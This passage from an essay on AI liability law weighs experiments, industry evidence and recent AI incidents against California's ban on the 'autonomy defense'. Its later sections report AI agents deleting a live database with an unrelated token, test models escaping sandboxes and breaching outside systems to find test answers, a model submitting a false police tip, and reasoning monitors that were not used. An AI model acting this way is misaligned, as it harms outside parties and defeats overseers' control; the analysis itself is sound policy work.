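None of these experiments compared juries that heard the autonomy defense with juries that did not, so any estimate of the defense's effect is rough. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, about a quarter of the answers gave the AI some fault, but only two of 389 gave it all the fault. If real jurors think similarly, the separate-actor argument would rarely win a case outright, but it might more often reduce the damages if a judge let jurors assign the AI a share of the fault. If jurors always gave the AI 15 percent of the fault and nobody had to pay that share, a strictly liable company would have the same incentives as at *q* = 0.15. In the earlier example, a *q* of 0.15 is too low to make the company drop human approval.

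Actual trials could produce higher or lower figures, because participants in these studies read short stories with settled facts and answered alone, while jurors hear lawyers and experts dispute the facts, receive instructions from a judge, and have to reach a verdict together. The payroll company's lawyer would stress how strangely the agent behaved, and the clinic's lawyer would stress the password in the file. The experiments also provide little evidence of how often jurors would accept the stronger argument, that a harm was unforeseeable.

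Most lawsuits settle before a jury hears them, so jurors' attitudes matter mainly by shaping lawyers' predictions of verdicts. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology study, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings could help hospitals decide whether to settle a case or buy an AI product. A company that wrongly expects jurors to blame the AI may therefore take too few precautions.

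### Games in which accidents cost money

In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), participants chose how much to spend on reducing the chance of an accident, knowing they would be liable for the harm under either strict liability or negligence. In theory, both rules lead to the same level of care if the negligence standard is set correctly. But McAdams (1998) reports that participants spent too much at first and too little later under strict liability, and closer to the best amount under negligence. The experiment had no version without liability, so it could not measure how much care liability adds, and it also had no one who suffered a loss from the accidents.

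In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) addressed both problems with an experiment in Jena, Germany. They recruited 192 students from the city's university, 180 of whom qualified for the main game by doing sums. A player with 40 tokens, worth about €6.70, faced a 5 percent chance in each round of causing an accident that wiped out another student's money. Paying one token cut the chance to 1 percent. A purely self-interested player would always pay under either liability rule but never without liability.

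| Rule | Average share of rounds in which players paid for safety | Players who almost never paid | Players who almost always paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Strict liability | 66% | 8% | 37% |
| Negligence | 70% | 10% | 43% |

Liability increased care, but by much less than the theory predicts. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant. Many students protected a stranger at their own expense even when the rules did not require it. The increase in care came mainly from players who described themselves as selfish. If companies care more about profit than students do, liability might affect them more than these averages suggest.

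Some players had at most 40 tokens and could not fully cover the victim's possible loss of 50, but they were about as careful as players who could. Under strict liability, with 40 tokens at risk, spending one token on care still saved an expected 1.6 tokens. Care would have stopped being worthwhile below 25 tokens, and no player had so little. The result therefore does not show that having too few assets is harmless. The small company in the earlier example could pay only a fifth of the possible loss, and the game did not test a shortfall that large.

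Jacob, Lambert and Garcia found in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* that insolvency reduced investment in safety in a game with two firms that caused harm together. They compared two ways of dividing liability, and which one worked better depended on the firms' relative ability to pay. The same could be true of a rich developer and a small deployer.

Liability may also influence people who have little to fear from it. In *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019), participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but could impose losses on strangers. In some versions, enforcement was too weak to deter a self-interested person. The abstract reports that liability rules strengthened considerate behavior, and suggests that strict liability did so more than negligence. A ban on the autonomy defense might work partly by signaling to managers that blaming the AI is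 unacceptable, even if their lawyers had never expected the defense to succeed.

These results may not carry over to companies. The Jena students decided alone, knew the exact odds and had a few euros at stake. In a company, engineers, managers and lawyers share the decision, nobody knows the odds, and an insurer may pay for the accident. Liability in the games was also automatic, whereas a real victim has to find out what happened and sue. The experiments support the prediction that liability increases care, but they can't be used to estimate how much more testing a developer would do.

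### Distance from the act

Experiments on cheating suggest a separate reason to worry about delegation. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Some participants reported ten rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them. The first study had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave very similar results.

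About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to 75 percent when they had to write a rule telling the machine what to report for each roll, and to 50 percent when they chose example data to train it. When they only set a dial between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit, about 15 percent were honest. Köbis and colleagues explain that people find it easier to cheat when they do not have to spell it out.

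Instructions in ordinary language, which is how people mostly direct today's AI agents, led to less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine assistants. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

Human and AI assistants differed more in how they responded. Human assistants often refused to cheat fully, although the researchers paid them to comply. Three of the four AI models complied with 98 percent of requests to cheat fully, and the other complied with 79 percent. Those models are now old, so current agents may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most.

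Setting the dial resembles the instruction in the false-invoice case, where the payroll company told its agent to keep the business profitable without saying how. If the law excused managers who set only a goal, they would have a financial reason to be vague as well as a psychological one. But the participants faced no liability for what their machines did, so the experiment does not show whether the risk of paying damages would have made their instructions more honest.

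## What changes in liability did in other industries

Real firms have faced changes in liability worth millions, far more than the few euros that students risk in laboratory experiments. California's ban on the autonomy defense is less than a year old, too recent for anyone to measure its effect on firms. Economists have instead studied how polluters, medical suppliers, aircraft owners and others responded when the law or a wave of lawsuits changed how much they might have to pay. They usually compare people or firms affected by the change with similar ones that were not. If both groups were following the same trend beforehand, a gap that opens afterward is probably an effect of the change. The method fails if something else happened to only one group at the same time.

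### Parent companies and polluting subsidiaries

When a subsidiary pollutes and cannot pay for the cleanup, its parent company can argue that the subsidiary acted on its own. The federal Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites liable for cleaning them up, which costs an average of $43 million per site on the government's priority list. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as an operator. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

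In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected broader tests for holding a parent company liable for a subsidiary's pollution. A parent could still be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, but generally not for appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budgets and monitoring its performance.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2021) compares plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies more protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. It uses the plants' toxic emissions reports to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, and adjusts for changes that affected all of a parent's plants or all users of a chemical. Ground pollution, Superfund's main target, rose by 5 to 9 percent in the affected regions relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, it rose by about 17 percent.

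Plants without a parent company showed no such increase, which suggests that the ruling caused it. Output and employment at the subsidiaries' plants did not measurably change, but Akey and Appel found that these plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer of the changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. In the accident model's terms, the care level fell and the activity level stayed about the same. The increase in pollution was concentrated among subsidiaries in poor financial condition, whose parents had been the most likely to have to pay. Pollution rose even though a separate federal law regulated waste at plants that were still operating.

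The main weakness is the data. Plants estimate their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can penalize false reports. Nearly 85 percent of the entries list no ground pollution, which makes an average percentage hard to interpret. But Akey and Appel found a similar increase when they looked only at plants that had reported ground pollution before the ruling.

*Bestfoods* strengthened a defense and AB 316 removes one, so banning the autonomy defense should push firms in the opposite direction. In both settings, a company says that the harm came from something it set up and profits from but did not direct. However, *Bestfoods* probably changed what companies expected to pay more than AB 316 does, because some courts had held parent companies liable under the broader tests, whereas no company is known to have won with the autonomy defense. If that defense did start to succeed, the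 damage could be greater than in the pollution case, because a subsidiary has its own assets to lose and an AI agent has none.

The ruling also gives parent companies a reason to stay out of their subsidiaries' operations. A parent might become liable if it sends its own employee to run a plant's waste disposal, but probably not if it only reads the financial reports. Courts would create the same incentive if they excused deployers who don't supervise their AI agents.

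### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A company that lacks this kind of protection can try to create it by giving the dangerous work to a separate company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. The damages are large, and the long delay gives a firm many ways to avoid paying them, including this one. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

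This evidence is weaker than the evidence on *Bestfoods*. Other things changed in those years, including federal regulation of workplace safety, and a new small company in a risky sector has not necessarily taken over a large company's work. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin examined a similar question by comparing laws on strict liability for polluters across states and over time. After accounting for the fact that states do not adopt such laws at random, they found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialized in the riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Strict liability can therefore reduce accidents even if it leaves some of the most dangerous work with judgment-proof firms.

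An AI developer could avoid liability in the same way by licensing its model to a start-up that sells the coding agent under its own name. This would be easier than moving a chemical process, since it requires a contract and some engineering rather than a new factory. But the clinic would notice its missing database within hours, so the start-up would have much less time to distribute its money and close. AB 316 also limits the developer's gain, since neither company could plead that the agent acted on its own.

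### Doctors who buy safety and suppliers who leave

Technology companies object that liability discourages useful products. Two studies by the same economists seem to point in opposite directions on this.

Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied states that capped what injured people could recover for pain and suffering. In data from 1985 to 2005, medical device patents in those states fell by about 14 percent relative to states without caps, although they should have increased if liability discourages invention. Patents on non-medical measuring and testing instruments did not fall, so a general decline in local invention does not explain the result.

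Galasso and Luo argue that doctors buy some devices partly to avoid lawsuits. A device that makes an operation less likely to go wrong is worth more to a surgeon who might otherwise face a large damages award. When a state caps those awards, the surgeon will pay less for the device, and fewer people try to invent it. The decline in patents was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and small and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics. It appeared mostly after five years. Patents are an imperfect measure of safety, though, and Galasso and Luo found no effect on the most or least valuable inventions.

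The other study began with a failed jaw implant. Its maker, Vitek, went bankrupt in June 1990 after facing many lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company took in a few thousand dollars in total from the product. It faced 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

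Lawsuits over silicone breast implants began at about the same time, and suppliers left the market. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. In one survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing lawsuits as the main reason. Many of those that stayed wanted buyers to promise to cover their losses and to prove they had the insurance and assets to do so.

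Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect on inventions. They compared implant patents with patents on other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had problems of their own. In the 2019 draft, which covers 1985 to 1995, they report that implant patents fell 36 percent relative to the others after 1990. Patents by American firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which sold to similar patients and had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that patients losing confidence in implants doesn't fully explain the decline. The suppliers patented as many new polymers as before.

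A simple model in the paper shows why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and the most that each implant maker would pay for a unit varies evenly from zero to $1. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half the makers buy. If each unit also brings an expected 50 cents in damages and legal costs, the most profitable price rises to 75 cents and only a quarter of the makers buy. Once the expected cost exceeds $1, no maker will pay enough to cover it, and the supplier does better to sell only to industries that don't sue it.

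The two results are compatible because the liability fell on different parties. The surgeons could reduce their risk by buying better devices, and they earned enough from operations to make that worthwhile. DuPont did not design the implants and had no practical way to make them safer, so its only effective precaution was to stop selling. Liability therefore tends to encourage safer technology when it falls on someone who can use or pay for that technology, and to discourage products when it falls on someone who has little control over the risk, earns little from the sale, and cannot estimate the damages.

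Neither event is much like a ban on the autonomy defense. The caps changed how much doctors owed, and the implant crisis was a wave of litigation rather than a change in the law. DuPont's experience is still relevant to a dispute over which defenses AB 316 leaves intact, because the company had good legal defenses and still faced ten years of lawsuits. A model supplier may therefore care more about whether a judge will dismiss the case early than about whether it can eventually win on foreseeability.

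Congress responded in 1998 by exempting material suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing or making implants. Implant patents began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not weigh this against injuries those devices might have caused.

Lawsuits against the makers of a product seem to do less lasting harm to innovation. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. According to their 2024 draft, during litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new device of the type it was being sued over. The number of new devices of other types did not fall, and the number of the affected types recovered soon after the litigation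 ended. Devices introduced during and after litigation were also safer, with adverse event reports less likely to involve death or injury. Companies may delay new devices partly because lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, since the plaintiff may use the new design as evidence against the old one.

### Pilots who could no longer sue

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 freed the makers of small aircraft from liability for planes more than 18 years old. Before then, people could sue a company over any plane it had ever built, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Most of the fleet was already past the age limit, so the pilots and owners of these planes immediately lost the right to sue the manufacturer over a crash.

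*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used federal registration and accident records to compare planes on either side of the age limit for manufacturer liability, before and after the law. Accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable, by about 13.6 percent according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners retired old planes sooner and flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The accidents pilots can do most to prevent, those that did not involve mechanical failure, fell notably.

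Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft put the decline at about 11 percent. As a check, they also ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no decline after that date. The evidence on behavior is weaker than the evidence on accidents, because the survey of flying hours covered only two years after the law was due to take effect, and the data on seat belts and flight plans came from planes that had crashed.

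The planes became safer after their manufacturers gained protection from liability, but this does not show that an autonomy defense would make AI agents safer. By design, the study holds the manufacturer's care constant, since Cessna could not redesign in 1994 a plane it had sold in 1970. It measures only how users respond when they can no longer shift their losses to the maker. A developer that updates its agent every month can still make it safer or less safe, and protection from liability would reduce its reason to make it safer. The pilots also had their own safety to protect, whereas the payroll company would not lose its own records if its agent deleted the clinic's. The company has a comparable reason to be careful only if the clinic can sue it successfully.

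Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes to this rise. It estimates that the accident rate rose by 25 to 35 percent because people kept flying old planes instead. Some bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability may not explain the whole fall in sales, because the early 1980s also brought a severe recession and very high interest rates. But it is plausible that higher prices pushed people toward less safe planes, and something similar could happen with AI. If established developers raised the price of a well-tested agent to cover their liability, some businesses might build their own from a free model with fewer safeguards.

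### When a rich defendant no longer pays for everyone

Most American states have restricted joint and several liability, often so that a defendant can owe the full damages only if it bears at least half of the blame. If deterrence depended mainly on rich defendants, these reforms should have led to more accidents.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, found fewer accidental deaths after states reformed the rule. Their 2009 draft uses American death certificates from 1981 to 2004 to compare states that had adopted a reform with those that had not yet done so. They left out car crashes, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits. Other accidental deaths, such as those from falls, drownings and fires, fell by about 3 percent after a reform, and by more once it had been in force for over five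 years. Deaths from car crashes and overdoses did not fall.

Their explanation concerns defendants whom nobody used to sue. Suppose a tenant slips on icy steps that a small contractor should have cleared for a rich landlord. Under joint liability, the tenant can collect the full damages from the landlord, who gains little by pursuing a contractor who cannot pay. A landlord who owes only their own share has a reason to bring the contractor into court and prove the contractor was careless. Even a contractor with little money must then spend time and effort on the case, and may be more careful to avoid it.

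This result is less secure than the one on aircraft. Death certificates do not record anyone's precautions, so the change in care is an inference. The decline in deaths was significant only among young children and people over 65, and there was almost no decline among people of working age. Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect in 2007. Carvell and colleagues say the results differ mainly because the earlier study included overdoses and theirs adjusted for each state's long-term trend. There is some support from medicine. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007 that found the same kind of reform reduced preventable complications.

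Another reform in the same data is closer to the autonomy defense, because it only reduced what defendants paid. Some states began subtracting victims' insurance payouts from damages. Carvell and colleagues estimate that accidental deaths rose by about 4.5 percent after this change, although the effect disappeared after four or five years. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had no clear effect on deaths.

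AB 316 preserves comparative fault, so a developer can still try to show that its customer was careless. If the payroll company had few assets, this would affect its behavior more than the clinic's compensation. That is an argument against the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to make careless AI companies and users jointly liable, but a weaker one when the developer can influence what its customers do. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that economists generally favor joint liability when one party is well placed to monitor the others, as a main contractor can monitor its subcontractors, and prefer each party to pay only its own share when the parties act independently. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can see when a customer has switched off approvals, so it is like the main contractor, whereas a developer that has published its model for anyone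 to download is not.

### Which findings carry over to AI

The pollution study is the best guide to how developers with substantial assets might behave, and its findings fit the accident model. Plants cut back on changes to equipment and processes, while simpler measures such as better record-keeping did not decline measurably. A developer that expected to escape liability might likewise keep its safety documents up to date but postpone an expensive redesign. The size of the effect does not apply to AB 316, which removes a much weaker defense than the one *Bestfoods* strengthened. A law that also barred the foreseeability argument would be a closer match.

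For deployers, the relevant studies are those of doctors and pilots, which found that liability affects both how users behave and what they buy. If the payroll company expects to pay for deleted databases, it should be more willing to pay for an agent that asks before deleting anything, and developers would then have a commercial reason to build one. This could work even if the developer were hard to sue, but only if customers can tell a safer agent from a more dangerous one. A payroll company may have only the developer's description to go on, while a surgeon can consult clinical trials and colleagues.

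The implant study matters most for companies that supply models to other businesses. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen. Harms in these fields are hard to predict, and many of the firms building products are start-ups that might go bankrupt, leaving the supplier as the only defendant worth suing. If a model developer earned $20,000 a year from small medical software companies and expected lawsuits over their software to cost it $100,000 a year, it would probably ban medical uses. If it earned $5 million a year from those companies, it would have reason to stay and make the model safer.

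Most developers could not leave the market for agents the way DuPont left the implant market, because agents are central to their business. They also have far more control over the final product than DuPont had. DuPont's polymer was the same material whether it went into a jaw or a car, but a developer's training and testing affect whether an agent will use a password it was never given. An exemption like the one Congress gave to material suppliers would therefore be too generous to most developers. It would better suit a supplier whose customer had retrained the model and removed its safeguards, since that supplier, like DuPont, could do little about the final product except refuse to sell.

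## What AI firms changed after lawsuits and incidents

The studies of other industries compare many plants, planes or patents before and after a change in liability. For AI companies, there are only a handful of cases so far, and no comparison group of similar companies without lawsuits or accidents. The cases still show what the companies changed, how soon, and what reasons they gave.

### Chatbots for teenagers

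Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, announced on October 29, 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from its main product, open-ended chats with AI characters, by November 25. The announcement came five months after a judge let Garcia's case proceed. Until the ban took effect, the company would limit minors to two hours of these chats a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune's *Character.AI bans teen chats amid lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny*. It also promised a system for checking users' ages.

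In the accident model, this was mainly a cut in activity level. Character.AI stopped offering teenagers long conversations instead of trying to make them safer, much as DuPont had left the implant market. Unlike DuPont, Character.AI controlled its product's design. It may have doubted that it could make the chats safe enough, or decided that teenagers brought in too little money to justify the risk.

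Lawsuits were one of several pressures on AI firms. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentions growing pressure from lawmakers. Character.AI cited regulators' questions about what teenagers might see as at least part of its reason for the ban, and the FTC was investigating seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, over chatbots' effects on children. These causes are hard to separate because a lawsuit over a child's death also attracts reporters and regulators.

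Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach" for their 16-year-old son, Adam. The same day, OpenAI published a promise to do better at helping people in need, according to Belanger's *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* (2025). It announced parental controls a week later and released them on September 29. Parents who link their account with their teenager's can reduce sensitive content and decide whether ChatGPT remembers past chats, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen's Suicide* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI promised in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

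The parental controls raise the level of care, but mainly for families who link their accounts. They do little for parents who don't know about them, and the same is true of the optional code that would have stopped Mallory Harcourt's son from driving her Tesla.

OpenAI could hardly have designed the controls in the week between the lawsuit and the announcement, so it had probably begun some of the work earlier. The lawsuit may have mainly affected when the company released them. Regulators were also taking more interest in chatbots that summer. Among customers, parents wanted protection, while other users complained about new restrictions.

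Tesla's conduct after the August 2025 *Benavides* verdict is harder to interpret because the company is still appealing. As long as it argues that its design was not defective, it has a reason not to present any new safety feature as a response to the verdict. Carmakers also update driver-assistance software regularly, so the timing of an improvement would not by itself show that the verdict caused it.

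### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. The incident resembled the invented dental clinic example. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

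PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's standard instructions both prohibited the agent from doing anything destructive unless the user asked. But the agent found an access token in an unrelated file, and the token allowed it to delete anything in the account. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that the rules did not stop the agent from using that access. Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to manage web addresses and did not know how much it allowed. Railway partly agrees. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed but the setup process made it easy to create one with too much access.

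By April 28, Railway had added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, during which the customer can undo them. Deletions on Railway's website already worked this way. A delay like this would have prevented most of the damage. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's permissions clearer.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, attributed the accident to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. His explanation combines two arguments, that the AI acted on its own and that the customer gave it too much power. California's AB 316 would probably not stop Railway from making either argument, because the ban covers those who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, and Railway only stored the database. The ban would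 cover Anthropic, PocketOS and the maker of Cursor. A law aimed at AI companies can therefore leave out a company that is well placed to prevent the harm.

Railway faced a modest legal threat. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and said PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Car rental businesses had spent a Saturday serving customers whose reservations had disappeared, and Crane had helped them reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. But Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion, which removed most of the potential damages. Most of the rest was financial loss of a kind that negligence law seldom compensates.

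Publicity better explains the speed of the change. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and Railway was trying to attract customers who build software with AI agents. Cooper also said the improvements under discussion with PocketOS were already in development before the accident, so the publicity may only have made Railway finish them sooner.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

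In the most serious case, OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with many of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep the models off the open internet. The models got around the controls and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

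Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible. It also reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so OpenAI faced possible criminal as well as civil liability. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Lack of intent would matter under hacking laws that require it, but it is not a defense to a negligence claim.

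OpenAI's longer account from August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contains much of the evidence a plaintiff in a negligence case would look for. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize what the May sighting meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen agents escaping their limits, although it could still argue that nobody had expected an attack on another company.

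The account also weakens any claim that OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used this software on many training runs and on most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company could defend switching off some safeguards on the grounds that it wanted to measure what the models could do without them, but monitoring the models wouldn't have prevented that.

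The test encouraged the behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. A developer could reduce this risk by removing tasks that have no solution or by rewarding agents for stopping.

OpenAI responded by adding precautions and pausing some of its work. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. After a severe alert, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also locked away the research model that had led the attack and paused some of its training of models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

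OpenAI had strong reasons to strengthen its safeguards even if it expected no lawsuit. The agents had also gained control of part of its research network and caused an outage, so the company was protecting itself as well as others. It attributed the stronger safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, Astra. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the disclosure that other AI executives were publicly demanding more details.

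The cost of the pause also suggests that compensating Hugging Face was not OpenAI's main concern. OpenAI said the work had caused significant cost and delay but gave no figures. If the pause cost $100 million and Hugging Face could have recovered $5 million, OpenAI would have to expect the pause to prevent twenty similar accidents to justify the expense. The pause would make more sense if the company feared a much larger accident, new regulation or the loss of customers.

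### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had accessed the systems of three outside organizations without permission. The first incident happened in April. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

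The exercises required the models to break into a fictional company, and the instructions said they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. When the three models found signs that their targets were real, the oldest recognized this and continued, Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model eventually stopped.

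Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. By August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had resumed them with a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. Before a test begins, they should check that the model cannot reach the internet, have it try to escape under supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable. They should also tell the model what it must not touch and monitor it throughout.

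The problem also arose in government testing. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real.

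The later explanation seems more candid, but it could hurt the company in court. Anthropic noted that it had described both tendencies in the safety reports it publishes with its models. A victim's lawyer could use those reports to argue that the behavior was foreseeable. The company would reply that knowing about a tendency is different from knowing that a partner had left the internet connected.

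OpenAI's disclosure is the clearest cause of Anthropic's review, because Anthropic names it. Members of Congress then added pressure. In a September 2 letter, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that the first incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic would have found it without OpenAI's example. He also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs as OpenAI had.

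Some of Anthropic's other safety work began before any of this became public. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic said it did the security work because its models were becoming more capable and it used agents heavily, which suggests that a developer may spend a lot on precautions without a lawsuit or a public accident. But in this work Anthropic largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the harm occurred.

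### Invented tips and unwanted forms

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a more ordinary accident. It had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the suspect's description, though the page contained no description.

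The instructions had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nothing else stopped the model from sending the form. This gap in the rules differs from the problem at PocketOS, where the access allowed what the written rules forbade.

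The police website had marked the tip as spam, so investigators never acted on it. The police, who learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them in October, called the delay "unacceptable". Other Claude models had worked around restrictions to get data that websites charged for, or had exploited flaws in outside servers. Anthropic said that in most cases the model had looked for a way around an obstacle instead of stopping.

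Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company was changing how it trains its models and had notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

The likely damages from a tip that went to a spam folder are close to zero, so the prospect of paying compensation cannot explain a measure this broad. Anthropic had other legal worries, since some of the websites belonged to government agencies and the FTC had begun investigating the company nine days before the announcement. The same weakness could also cause much greater harm if a customer asked an agent to fill in a tax return or a medical form.

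### Who took the blame, and who paid

None of the developers publicly denied responsibility on the grounds that its model had acted on its own. OpenAI came closest when it warned that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", but it used the phrase to describe the danger and admitted that the incident should never have happened. Newspapers wrote that its model had gone "rogue", while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

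Anthropic's July account mentioned its partner's part in the misunderstanding but said the company was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic thereby took responsibility for fixing the problem without conceding legal liability. Either company could still argue in court that its partner, its victim or bad luck was partly at fault. The word "rogue" came from Railway, which had not built the agent.

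These statements are weak evidence of how companies would defend a lawsuit. A company that wants customers to trust its agents gains little from saying publicly that it cannot control them. In court, where its lawyers choose the arguments, it has more reason to stress how unpredictable the agents are.

The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in July and August describe helping victims but do not mention paying them. OpenAI assisted Hugging Face's investigation and gave it access to models for defending its systems, while Anthropic said it was working with two of the affected organizations to repair the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. Such help may suit a victim that does business with AI developers better than a lawsuit would, though a company with no such relationship, like the clinic, might prefer money.

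### The FTC's investigation

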